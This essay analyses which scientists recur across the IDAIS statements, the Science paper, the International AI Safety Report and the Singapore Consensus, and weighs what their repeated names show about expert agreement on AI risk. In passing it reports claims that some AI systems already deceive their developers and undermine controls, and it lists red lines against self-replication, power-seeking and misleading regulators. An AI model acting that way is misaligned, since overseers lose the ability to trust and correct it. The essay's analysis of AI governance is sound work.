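# Overlapping signatories of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

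## What are these documents, and what does a name on each of them mean?

Since 2023, scientists from China, the West and Singapore have published four sets of international documents on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They are a paper in the journal *Science*, the signed statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a review of evidence called the International AI Safety Report ("the Report"), and a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. A few scientists are named on all four, including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, also of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's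 Institute for AI Industry Research.

How much an outsider can infer from these repeated names depends on what each person did to get onto each list. Some signed a statement of belief, while others wrote part of a text, commented on a draft, or attended a meeting in Singapore.

### The *Science* paper

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies were racing to build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, while research on keeping such systems under control lagged behind. A first version appeared online in October 2023, and the final version came out in *Science* on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second international summit on AI safety. Most of the 25 authors are computer scientists, but they include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

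Much of the article consists of demands. It calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It says regulators should protect whistleblowers, require developers to register key information about their most advanced systems, and give outside auditors deep access to those systems from the start of development. Developers would have to produce a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable risk. For exceptionally capable future systems, governments should be ready to license development and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. The article describes itself as a "short consensus paper", and the University of Oxford (2024) used similar words in its press announcement.

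Academic authorship can mean that a person did some of the work, or that they read the result and agreed with it. Some readers asked which it meant here, because Kahneman died in March 2024, two months before publication, and could not have consented to the last edits. Those replying from the authors' side said he had approved the manuscript after peer review, before the journal's editorial changes, and so had approved everything of substance. One of them also recalled, with some hesitation, that the living authors had not gone through a further round of approval either. If that is right, the 25 names are evidence that each person agreed with the argument as it stood after peer review. They are weaker evidence of agreement with the exact printed wording, and no evidence of who drafted what.

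### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS began in the same month as the preprint, when Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's research group at Berkeley, published the resulting statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Four more meetings have followed, in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, runs the series with different partners each time. The partners in Shanghai included the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Participants talk for a few days, then agree on and sign a statement of one or several pages, which the organisers publish in English and Chinese. In Beijing and Shanghai they also took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company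 executives.

The statements build on one another, at least up to 2025:

- **Oxford, October 2023.** The signatories wrote that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, to impose independent audits, and to define "red lines" whose crossing would mean immediate shutdown of the system and all its copies.
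- **Beijing, March 2024.** In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) the participants named five such lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to do any of these things.
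- **Venice, September 2024.** Here the question was enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* has developers demonstrating to their own national authorities that their systems will not cross the Beijing lines, with an international body to set standards for checking. Countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance. The signatories also wanted agreements on emergency preparedness and more money for research on verification.
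- **Shanghai, July 2025.** Citing evidence that some existing systems already deceive their developers and undermine their controls, the signatories asked for mandatory safety assurances from developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design.
- **London, April 2026.** The main subject changed from AI systems that escape control to people who misuse them. The participants predicted that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse was not far behind. They asked states, the US and China above all, to treat this as a common threat.

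The London text is also the most detailed of the five. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), from Zhang's institute, reproduces it in full. The measures include thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay. The signatories wanted these in a legal compact because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. They also asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. The text mentions loss of control near the end, as one of the broader risks for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

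The signatories of the early Oxford and Beijing statements asked AI developers to devote at least a third of their research and development spending to safety, the same fraction as in the *Science* paper. Six people put their names to all three texts, so the match is not surprising.

Signing is the strongest commitment in any of the four sets. The statements use the first person plural throughout ("we believe", "we recommend", "we assess"), and a signatory adopts those sentences as their own view. Signatories can take part remotely, as Bengio did when he signed the Shanghai statement, according to Huanqiu's *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (2025). They also need not be scientists, and the Venice list includes Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and four members of the Safe AI Forum's staff.

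The exact number of signatories is uncertain. CHAI's list for Oxford has 19 names, while the IDAIS website tags 20 people as signatories. The extra one is Conor McGurk, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum. For Beijing, the newsletter *AI Safety in China #13* gives 24, including UK government officials, while the website tags 25 people, none of them listed with a UK government post. The website has 33 for Venice. For Shanghai, TMTPost, a Chinese technology news site, reported that Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed alongside more than 20 other experts. Any count of overlaps that uses these lists could be off by a name or two.

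### The International AI Safety Report

The Report began more officially, when world leaders at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, mandated a shared base of evidence on advanced AI. Bengio became its chair, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people might manage those risks. It drops some topics the first edition covered, such as bias and copyright, to focus on risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. Unlike the *Science* paper and the IDAIS statements, it makes no specific policy recommendations.

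More than a hundred experts had some part in it, and the parts differ a great deal:

- The chair has ultimate responsibility for the Report and oversees it from beginning to end.
- Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and 31 further writers produced the text of the second edition. Together with the chair they had full discretion over its content.
- Twenty-four Senior Advisers, researchers from universities and other institutions, reviewed a consolidated draft. Russell, Yao and Zhang belong to this group, and so does Hinton.
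- The Expert Advisory Panel reviewed the same draft. Governments and international organisations nominate its members. The second edition names 29 countries, China among them, along with the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The United States is not on the list.

Civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also commented. The writers considered all this feedback and adopted it "where appropriate", so the decision was theirs. A Senior Adviser could therefore object to a passage, be overruled and still be listed as a contributor.

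According to a disclaimer at the front, the Report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported the work. It is unusual for such a notice to cover even the chair, but a review of evidence should reflect the research, including findings that its writers find unconvincing. A separate note states that the Expert Advisory Panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach. A government's nominee on the panel is therefore evidence that the government took part, but not that the government or the nominee agrees with the Report.

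### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the newest of the four documents and takes much of its material from the Report. It sets out the research that more than a hundred people from 11 countries thought most needed doing when they met in Singapore in April 2025, at a meeting the country hosted. It sorts this research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening once a system is in use. Policy research was out of scope. It describes the Report as "backed by 33 governments", but the disclaimer qualifies "backed", since the governments had supported a review without adopting its findings.

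A second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the list. It made societal resilience, meaning preparation for the failures and misuse that prevention does not stop, a separate fourth area. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight.

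Both editions have three kinds of participants. A steering committee directs the work. In 2025 it was called the Expert Planning Committee and had eight members, all of whom stayed when it grew to 14 in 2026. Writing coordinators, five in 2025 and seven in 2026, handle the text. Everyone else is a contributor, which in practice means a conference participant who had the chance to comment.

The steering committee's role in drafting the text seems to have changed between the editions. In 2025 its members designed the draft that went out for consultation. According to the 2026 edition, the committee received the draft for feedback, along with the conference participants. Three lead writers now head the writing team, and none of them sits on the committee. So a seat on the 2025 committee is somewhat better evidence that a person shaped the document than a seat on the 2026 committee, although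 members may well have done more than the short description of the process mentions.

Contributors had several rounds to comment, in writing and in person, after which the text was supposed to contain "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". The published description of the process includes no step at which each contributor approves the final version. It is reasonable to assume that most contributors agree with most of the text, but a name on the list does not establish that a particular person does, or that they agree with any particular research priority.

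Under the disclaimer here, contributors take part "in their individual capacities", and their views need not be those of their organisations. The list includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, but their names don't commit those companies to anything. The Report's disclaimer goes further and separates the text from the people who worked on it.

Of the four, only the IDAIS statements have signatories in the strict sense. The Report has none. Russell and Yao reviewed a draft of it, so saying they "signed" it misrepresents a review as an endorsement.

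| Document | Type of text | Roles | What a name commits its bearer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* paper (2024) | Journal article with policy demands | 25 authors | The argument as it stood after peer review |
| IDAIS statements (2023–2026) | Short joint statements addressed mainly to governments and developers | Signatories, from about 20 to 33 where a count exists | The claims and requests in the statement, as a personal view |
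| The Report (2025, 2026) | Review of evidence without policy recommendations | Chair, writers, Senior Advisers, Expert Advisory Panel | Chair: responsibility for the whole. Writers: joint control of the content. Advisers and panel: having reviewed a draft. |
| Singapore Consensus (2025, 2026) | List of technical research priorities | Steering committee, writing coordinators, about a hundred contributors | Committee: having directed the work. Coordinators: having handled the text. Contributors: having taken part as individuals. |

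## Which people appear on several of the lists, and why?

Five people have a named role in all four sets of documents: Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang and Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley. Counting only the newest edition of each document excludes Song, because she advised on the Report in 2024 and 2025 but not in 2026. The same count a year earlier would have left out only Yao, who joined the Singapore Consensus for its second edition.

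Another five people are on three of the four lists: Hinton; Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for AI governance; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Sören Mindermann, an AI researcher who has worked at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded; and Benjamin Prud'homme, who is on Mila's staff. The table also includes two well-known people who are on only two lists. Max Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, and Gillian Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University.

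| Person | *Science* paper | IDAIS statements signed | The Report | Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Author | All five | Chair, all editions | Steering committee, 2025 and 2026 |
| Stuart Russell | Author | All five | Senior Adviser, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Steering committee, 2025 and 2026 |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Author | All five | Senior Adviser, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Steering committee, 2025 and 2026 |
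| Andrew Yao | Author | All five | Senior Adviser, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Steering committee, 2026 |
| Dawn Song | Author | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Senior Adviser, 2024 and 2025 | Steering committee, 2025 and 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Author | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | Senior Adviser, 2025 and 2026 | – |
| Xue Lan | Author | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | – | Steering committee, 2025 and 2026 |
| Sören Mindermann | Author | – | Scientific lead, 2024 and 2025; adviser to the chair, 2026 | Writing coordinator, 2025; lead writer, 2026 |
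| Yi Zeng | – | Oxford, Beijing, Venice | Expert Advisory Panel (for China), 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Contributor, 2025 |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | – | Venice, Shanghai | Secretariat, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Contributor, 2025 |
| Max Tegmark | – | Oxford, Shanghai | – | Steering committee, 2025 and 2026; writing coordinator, 2025 |
| Gillian Hadfield | Author | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai | – | – |

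The Report counts as three editions here because an interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May, before the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Zeng was China's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel for both, and his name still appears in the author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For the first Singapore meeting, *The Singapore Consensus*, whose writing was coordinated by Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), lists everyone who contributed. Chinese names appear in either order (Lan Xue and Xue Lan are the same person), so a careless search will miss some repeats.

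The IDAIS column is the least certain. The Oxford names are reliable because *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives 19 signatories, and IDAIS tags all of them on its website. The tags are incomplete for Shanghai, but IDAIS's list for that meeting is fuller, with 32 names. IDAIS's list for Venice omits Song and Zhang, although the tags include both. For London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders and mentions "numerous other prominent AI researchers". The counts below therefore stop at Shanghai, and adding London could raise them but not lower them.

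The 2026 Report also thanks many informal reviewers, whom the table and the total of ten recurring names leave out. Three of them have also signed an IDAIS statement and contributed to the Singapore Consensus: Adam Gleave, who runs the non-profit research group FAR.AI; Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety; and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Including them would bring the total to thirteen.

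### How large is the overlap?

Nine of the *Science* paper's 25 authors signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. They are the five people on all four lists, plus Hinton, Xue, Hadfield and Gao Qiqi, a Fudan University professor who signed in Shanghai in 2025. The proportion is very different in other groups.

| Group | People | Signed an IDAIS statement, 2023–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
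| Singapore steering committee, 2025 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Singapore steering committee, 2026 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| *Science* authors | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| Senior Advisers to the Report, May 2024 | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Senior Advisers to the Report, January 2025 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| Senior Advisers to the Report, February 2026 | 24 | 4 | 17% |
| Other Singapore contributors, 2026 | 94 | 9 | 10% |
| Writers of the Report, February 2026 | 33 | 1 | 3% |
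| Expert Advisory Panel, January 2025 | 33 | 1 | 3% |

The overlap is greatest among the people who oversee the documents. More than half of the 2026 Singapore Consensus's committee had signed an IDAIS statement, but only about a tenth of its ordinary contributors had. The Report's chair has signed every IDAIS statement, but of the 33 people who wrote the February 2026 edition, only Elizabeth Seger, a digital policy researcher, had signed one, in Oxford.

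Governments and international organisations choose the panel's members, and only one member, Zeng, is also an IDAIS signatory. The overlap is small partly because each country has one seat and many panel countries have no IDAIS signatory they could have nominated. But the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada each had several, and for the January 2025 edition all three nominated people in government posts instead. Canada, whose signatories include Bengio and Hinton, nominated its Chief Science Advisor, Mona Nemer.

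Nine Senior Advisers left and one joined between the January 2025 and February 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report. Song and Ed Felten of Princeton, both Oxford signatories, were among those who left. Because so many left at once, there is no particular reason to think Song's absence is significant. Hinton was not an adviser in May 2024, two months after he signed the Beijing statement, but he was one by January 2025.

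The 25 *Science* authors, the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore committee and the 24 Senior Advisers to the 2026 Report make 63 entries but 52 people. Eight people appear more than once, all of them *Science* authors. Russell, Yao and Zhang are in all three groups. Bengio, Song, Xue and Tegan Maharaj, a machine learning researcher at Mila, are also on the Singapore committee, and Hinton is also a Senior Adviser.

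The first four IDAIS statements carry 110 signatures from 58 people, half of whom signed only once. Seven people signed all four (counting Zhang at Venice): the four founders, Hadfield, Gleave and Fynn Heide, who heads the Safe AI Forum. Twenty-six of the 58 have also had some role in the Singapore Consensus.

### Why do the same people keep being asked?

Fame partly explains the overlap. Three of the ten people who recur have won the Turing Award, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Anyone listing eminent computer scientists who worry about extreme risks would probably start with them. There are even fewer candidates for a meeting between China and the West. *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, focuses on meetings about catastrophic risks from "misaligned" systems, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers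 did not intend, with participants from at least American and Chinese institutions. Few senior Chinese scientists had spoken publicly about such risks when IDAIS began.

But fame can't explain why Mindermann and Prud'homme appear on several lists, since they are hardly known outside the field. Nor does it explain why eight of the ten recurring people have worked at three institutions. Yao, Zhang and Xue are at Tsinghua, where each heads a different institute. Russell and Song are at Berkeley. Bengio, Mindermann and Prud'homme have all been at Mila.

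#### Hosts and convenors

The people who run the meetings are often named on the documents. FAR.AI organised the first dialogue with Russell's centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). CHAI's press release listed Heide as the contact, at a FAR.AI address. The Safe AI Forum, which Heide co-founded, was still a FAR.AI project at the time of the Venice meeting, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). So Gleave and Heide, two of the three non-founders who signed all of the first four statements, ran the organisations behind the series.

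People from the local host institutions also sign the statements. Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute, signed in Venice, where the institute was a co-host. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, where Yao, two of his colleagues from the institute and two researchers from the laboratory signed. Robert Trager, whose AI governance initiative at Oxford co-hosted the London meeting, had signed the previous three statements.

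The Singapore committee grew in a similar way. When it expanded from eight members to 14, four of the six new members had already worked on the first edition. Three had been contributors, and Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had been a writing coordinator. The other two, Yao and Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, had no role in 2025. Their institutions had co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai ten months before the second Singapore meeting. Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory. This does not prove that the Shanghai meeting led to the invitations. Yao had known several committee members since at least 2023 and could have joined without it.

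The same people also take part in other events. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, held a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Of the seven guests it named in its account, five later had a role in the Singapore Consensus: Bengio, Zhang, Zhou, Zeng and the Singaporean official He Ruimin. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, now sits on the committee with three of those five.

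Three events in spring 2026 illustrate how often they can meet. Tsinghua AIR reported that IDAIS met at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) reports that Xue and Tegmark spoke on 30 April at an event on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders convened on Capitol Hill. Both were on the steering committee of the second Singapore meeting, which began less than three weeks later.

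#### Shared writers and secretariats

The documents also build on one another, which creates work for people who know the earlier ones. The 2025 Singapore Consensus takes its definition of general-purpose AI from the Report and links its risk assessment chapter to the Report's corresponding chapter. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call the document an "agenda-focused complement" to the Report. It makes sense for people who worked on the Report to write such a text, and the organisers had them do so.

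Mindermann has been the most consistently involved of them. After co-writing the *Science* paper, he was scientific lead of the Report's 2024 and 2025 editions, and the 2025 Singapore list includes the Report in his affiliation. He advised the chair during planning for the 2026 edition, then became a consultant to it. He is now one of the three lead writers of the Singapore Consensus. Another is Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who was in the Report's writing group for all three editions. The third, Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, is not one of the Report's writers.

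Kwan Yee Ng, also of Concordia AI, has written for every edition of the Report. She was a contributor in Singapore in 2025, and in 2026 she coordinated writing and worked in the secretariat. Prud'homme has been in the Report's secretariat from the start, alongside staff of the British government's AI institute. Casper and Ng are on only two of the four sets of documents, so they don't count as recurring names, but they probably influenced the wording of those two sets more than most of the people who do count.

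Some organisations now have people at several levels of the same project. Bengio and colleagues' contributor pages for the 2026 Singapore Consensus show three such cases:

- Concordia AI has its founder on the steering committee, two writing coordinators and two members of the secretariat. Ng holds both of the last two roles.
- The Future of Life Institute has its president, Tegmark, on the committee, one writing coordinator and one person in the secretariat.
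- IMDA, a Singapore government agency, has one committee member, two writing coordinators and four people in the secretariat, one of whom is also a coordinator.

Denise Wong, an IMDA official, represents Singapore on the Report's Expert Advisory Panel, and Ong Chen Hui, IMDA's assistant chief executive, signed the Venice statement. Mila's main link is to the Report, whose secretariat it shares with the British institute. Two of its people, Bengio and Maharaj, are also on the Singapore committee.

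#### The Chinese side

Six of the ten recurring people are scientists or staff based, according to most of the lists, in Canada or the United States. The other four, Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng, are based in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the best account of how some of the four reached this position, in its study of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. Concern about AI safety in China began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Over the following years, a few "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their standing and contacts to push an issue up the government's agenda, took part in both the growing international discussion of frontier risks and China's own debate about how to govern AI. Carnegie describes CnAISDA as the culmination of those efforts.

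Carnegie names Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, among these people. It describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. All three signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Their domestic and international roles probably reinforce each other, because foreign organisers who want Chinese participants with access to government have few people to ask, and those who attend gain contacts that few others have. Domestic and international work also overlapped in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that scientists signed the IDAIS statement on the sidelines of the World AI Conference, where CnAISDA hosted the first plenary session on AI safety.

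Carnegie has its own links to this network. Its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, signed the Venice statement, and the 2026 Report lists Carnegie's Scott Singer among its writers. These links give Carnegie good access to the people it describes, but it is not an outside observer.

Influence in Beijing is not enough to get a person onto every list. Fu Ying has signed three IDAIS statements but has no role in the *Science* paper, the Report or the Singapore Consensus. Those three documents are mainly the work of researchers, while IDAIS addresses governments directly and has more use for a former diplomat like her.

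## Do the repeated names show broad scientific agreement?

The repeated names are only limited evidence of broad scientific agreement. They show that a small group of scientists has held similar views for several years, but not how widely other researchers share them. Support among AI researchers in general varies by view. Surveys suggest wide support for more safety research. Many researchers also think AI could cause a catastrophe, but few call that their main worry.

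### What does each document claim agreement about?

Russell, quoted in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, called the *Science* paper "a consensus paper by leading experts". Yet Bengio and colleagues wrote in its abstract that there was "a lack of consensus" about how to manage extreme risks. Both statements can be true, because Russell was talking about the 25 authors, who had agreed on a plan to propose to the field, and the abstract was about the field as a whole. Oxford's announcement added that such a large and international group of experts had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers in this area. That may be right, but it only concerns agreement among those 25 people.

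IDAIS calls its texts consensus statements, and the consensus is among those who signed. According to Fortune (2024), the signatories in Venice warned that loss of control or malicious use could bring "catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity". Anyone who can't accept a statement can decline to sign it, so the published list will always look unanimous, regardless of how much the wider field agrees.

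The Singapore Consensus claims less. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific consensus on technical research priorities, "not a policy document". A researcher who finds talk of extinction far-fetched could still want better tests of how well AI models can hack, and accept most of the priorities. In places, though, the text goes beyond priorities. It reports a "broad expectation in the scientific community" that hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, will spread and cause disruption within months. The passage cites no survey to support this claim about what scientists in general believe.

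The Report summarises evidence, some of which points in different directions. People who expect very different futures can all accept its statement that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

The Report also has rules for handling disagreement, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a document of principles and procedures. The writers are asked to state where experts agree and to explain where and why they don't. The chair and secretariat first try to reach consensus within the Expert Advisory Panel. If they fail, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

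The procedures don't extend this option to the Senior Advisers, so if Russell or Yao had objected to a passage, readers might never know. The detailed procedures covered only the interim version and the first full edition. But the government's web page on Bengio's report, updated in July 2025 while the second edition was being prepared, still said the Report could note dissenting views.

Agreement with one document is weak evidence of agreement with another, because the documents make such different claims. The 2026 Report lists Arvind Narayanan as a Senior Adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a writer. Both are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", and their work on the Report does not imply that they would sign the Oxford statement on existential risk.

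### How much does each further name add?

A person who appears on four lists still adds only one opinion. Bengio's five IDAIS signatures show that his view has been stable and that he is willing to defend it in public, but they don't show that more scientists agree with him. It is harder to say how much weight 25 different people add to one person's opinion.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), which asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Counting heads is an obvious method, and Goldman argued that it often fails. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and we then learn that Y believes it too. How much Y adds depends on this ratio:

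P(Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y believes the claim, given that X does and it is false)

If Y would follow X in either case, the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's extreme case is a guru with slavish followers, where a thousand believers count for no more than the guru alone. Y's agreement does add evidence if Y would sometimes have noticed a mistake and refused to go along with it, even if Y is not completely independent of X.

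David Coady replied in "When Experts Disagree" (2006) that Goldman's principle does not always hold. Even people who defer entirely to an expert have usually chosen which expert to follow, and they may have chosen well. In that case, the size of an expert's following is some evidence that the expert is reliable. Coady agreed that counting supporters is often a bad idea and defended it only with qualifications.

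The scientists on these lists judge arguments for themselves. Russell and Yao have each done decades of research, and each could probably spot a bad argument that the other had missed, so Goldman's ratio should be above 1. Coady's point may also apply, since the organisers who keep inviting Bengio presumably have reasons to trust his judgement. But these people have met repeatedly and commented on the same drafts, and the Singapore Consensus takes much of its material from the Report. An error in one of their shared sources is therefore likely to mislead many of them.

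A standard formula from statistics gives a feel for the size of the effect:

effective number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their opinions, which is 0 if the opinions are unconnected and 1 if they always match. The formula comes from averaging estimates of the same quantity. If n people make independent errors of variance σ², their average has variance σ²/n. If their errors are correlated, the variance rises to σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is how many people with independent errors would give an equally precise average.

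| Average correlation r | 25 people count as | 100 people count as | Upper limit, however many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With r = 0.3, the *Science* paper, which has 25 authors, would count as about 3.0 independent opinions, and the hundred or so contributors in Singapore would count as about 3.3. I chose 0.3 only as an illustration, and I know of no measurement of r for these scientists.

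Once a list has a couple of dozen like-minded people, adding more of them provides very little further evidence of broad scientific agreement. Adding someone who reached the same view in a different way, such as through work on computer security, would be stronger evidence.

The formula treats all correlation as shared error, but experts may also agree because the evidence is good. A hundred astronomers will give the same time for the next eclipse, and their agreement is no reason to discount them. Ideally r would measure how often people are wrong together, but that can't be checked until the truth is known, and for catastrophic risks from future AI it isn't. So the formula shows that the length of the list is a poor reason to believe the signatories, but not that they are mistaken or that their evidence is weak.

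The same discount applies to surveys, since thousands of researchers can share a mistake too. With r = 0.3, 2,778 respondents would count as only 3.3 independent ones. Surveys can still show how common a view is, because they also reach people who would never have signed.

### What do researchers outside the lists think?

The best-known evidence is from October 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Newer surveys have used other methods. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) emailed researchers with AI papers on a preprint site. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its own community for a report on the future of the field (sample details in AAAI, 2025). *Prioritization of Risks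 from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The most recent results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports predictions from a standing panel.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
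| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 researchers, 15% of those contacted | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 usable replies to 99,516 invitations (4.3%) | What one thing most worries you about AI? | Existential risk: 3% of researchers |
| AAAI | 2024–25 | 475 people, about 20% of them students | Which comes first, an acceptable balance of risks and benefits or the direct pursuit of human-level AI? | Balance of risks and benefits: 77% |
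| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 experts | How likely is each of 24 risks to cause a catastrophe within five years, without new safeguards? | At least 10% on average for 18 of the 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | A panel of AI experts | How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100? | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

#### Is catastrophe a real possibility?

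According to Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), between 38% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 2026 panel's median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is also well above zero, even if AI progress is slow.

The percentages in the table are not directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity. They also reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise much more than they would a median. Definitions made a large difference within the 2026 panel too. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. On this question the experts were more worried than the general public, whose figure was 35%.

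Some researchers distrust the 2023 result. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, argued in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking people to estimate the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an extinction threat. He is also a Senior Adviser to the 2026 Report.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, responds in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to a related criticism, that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This is a good reply to that criticism but a weaker one to Dietterich's, because people who have hardly thought about a subject may be especially easily swayed by how a question is put.

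#### Is it the main worry?

Few researchers named the concerns of the early IDAIS statements when O'Donovan and colleagues asked them an open-ended question about their worries. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. This is close to what the early IDAIS statements were about, but even with existential risk added, the total is at most about 7%. The London statement of 2026 focuses on misuse, which is closer to the researchers' most common worry.

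The 3% figure is compatible with the 5% median, because a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The open question also doesn't measure how seriously people take their second or third concern. Still, the respondents were optimistic overall, as 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks and only 9% thought the risks were greater.

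The response rate was 4.3%, so these numbers need some caution. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The survey was available only in English, and 8% of respondents who named a country worked in China, so it provides little evidence about whether Yao, Zhang and Xue are typical of Chinese researchers.

#### What should happen next?

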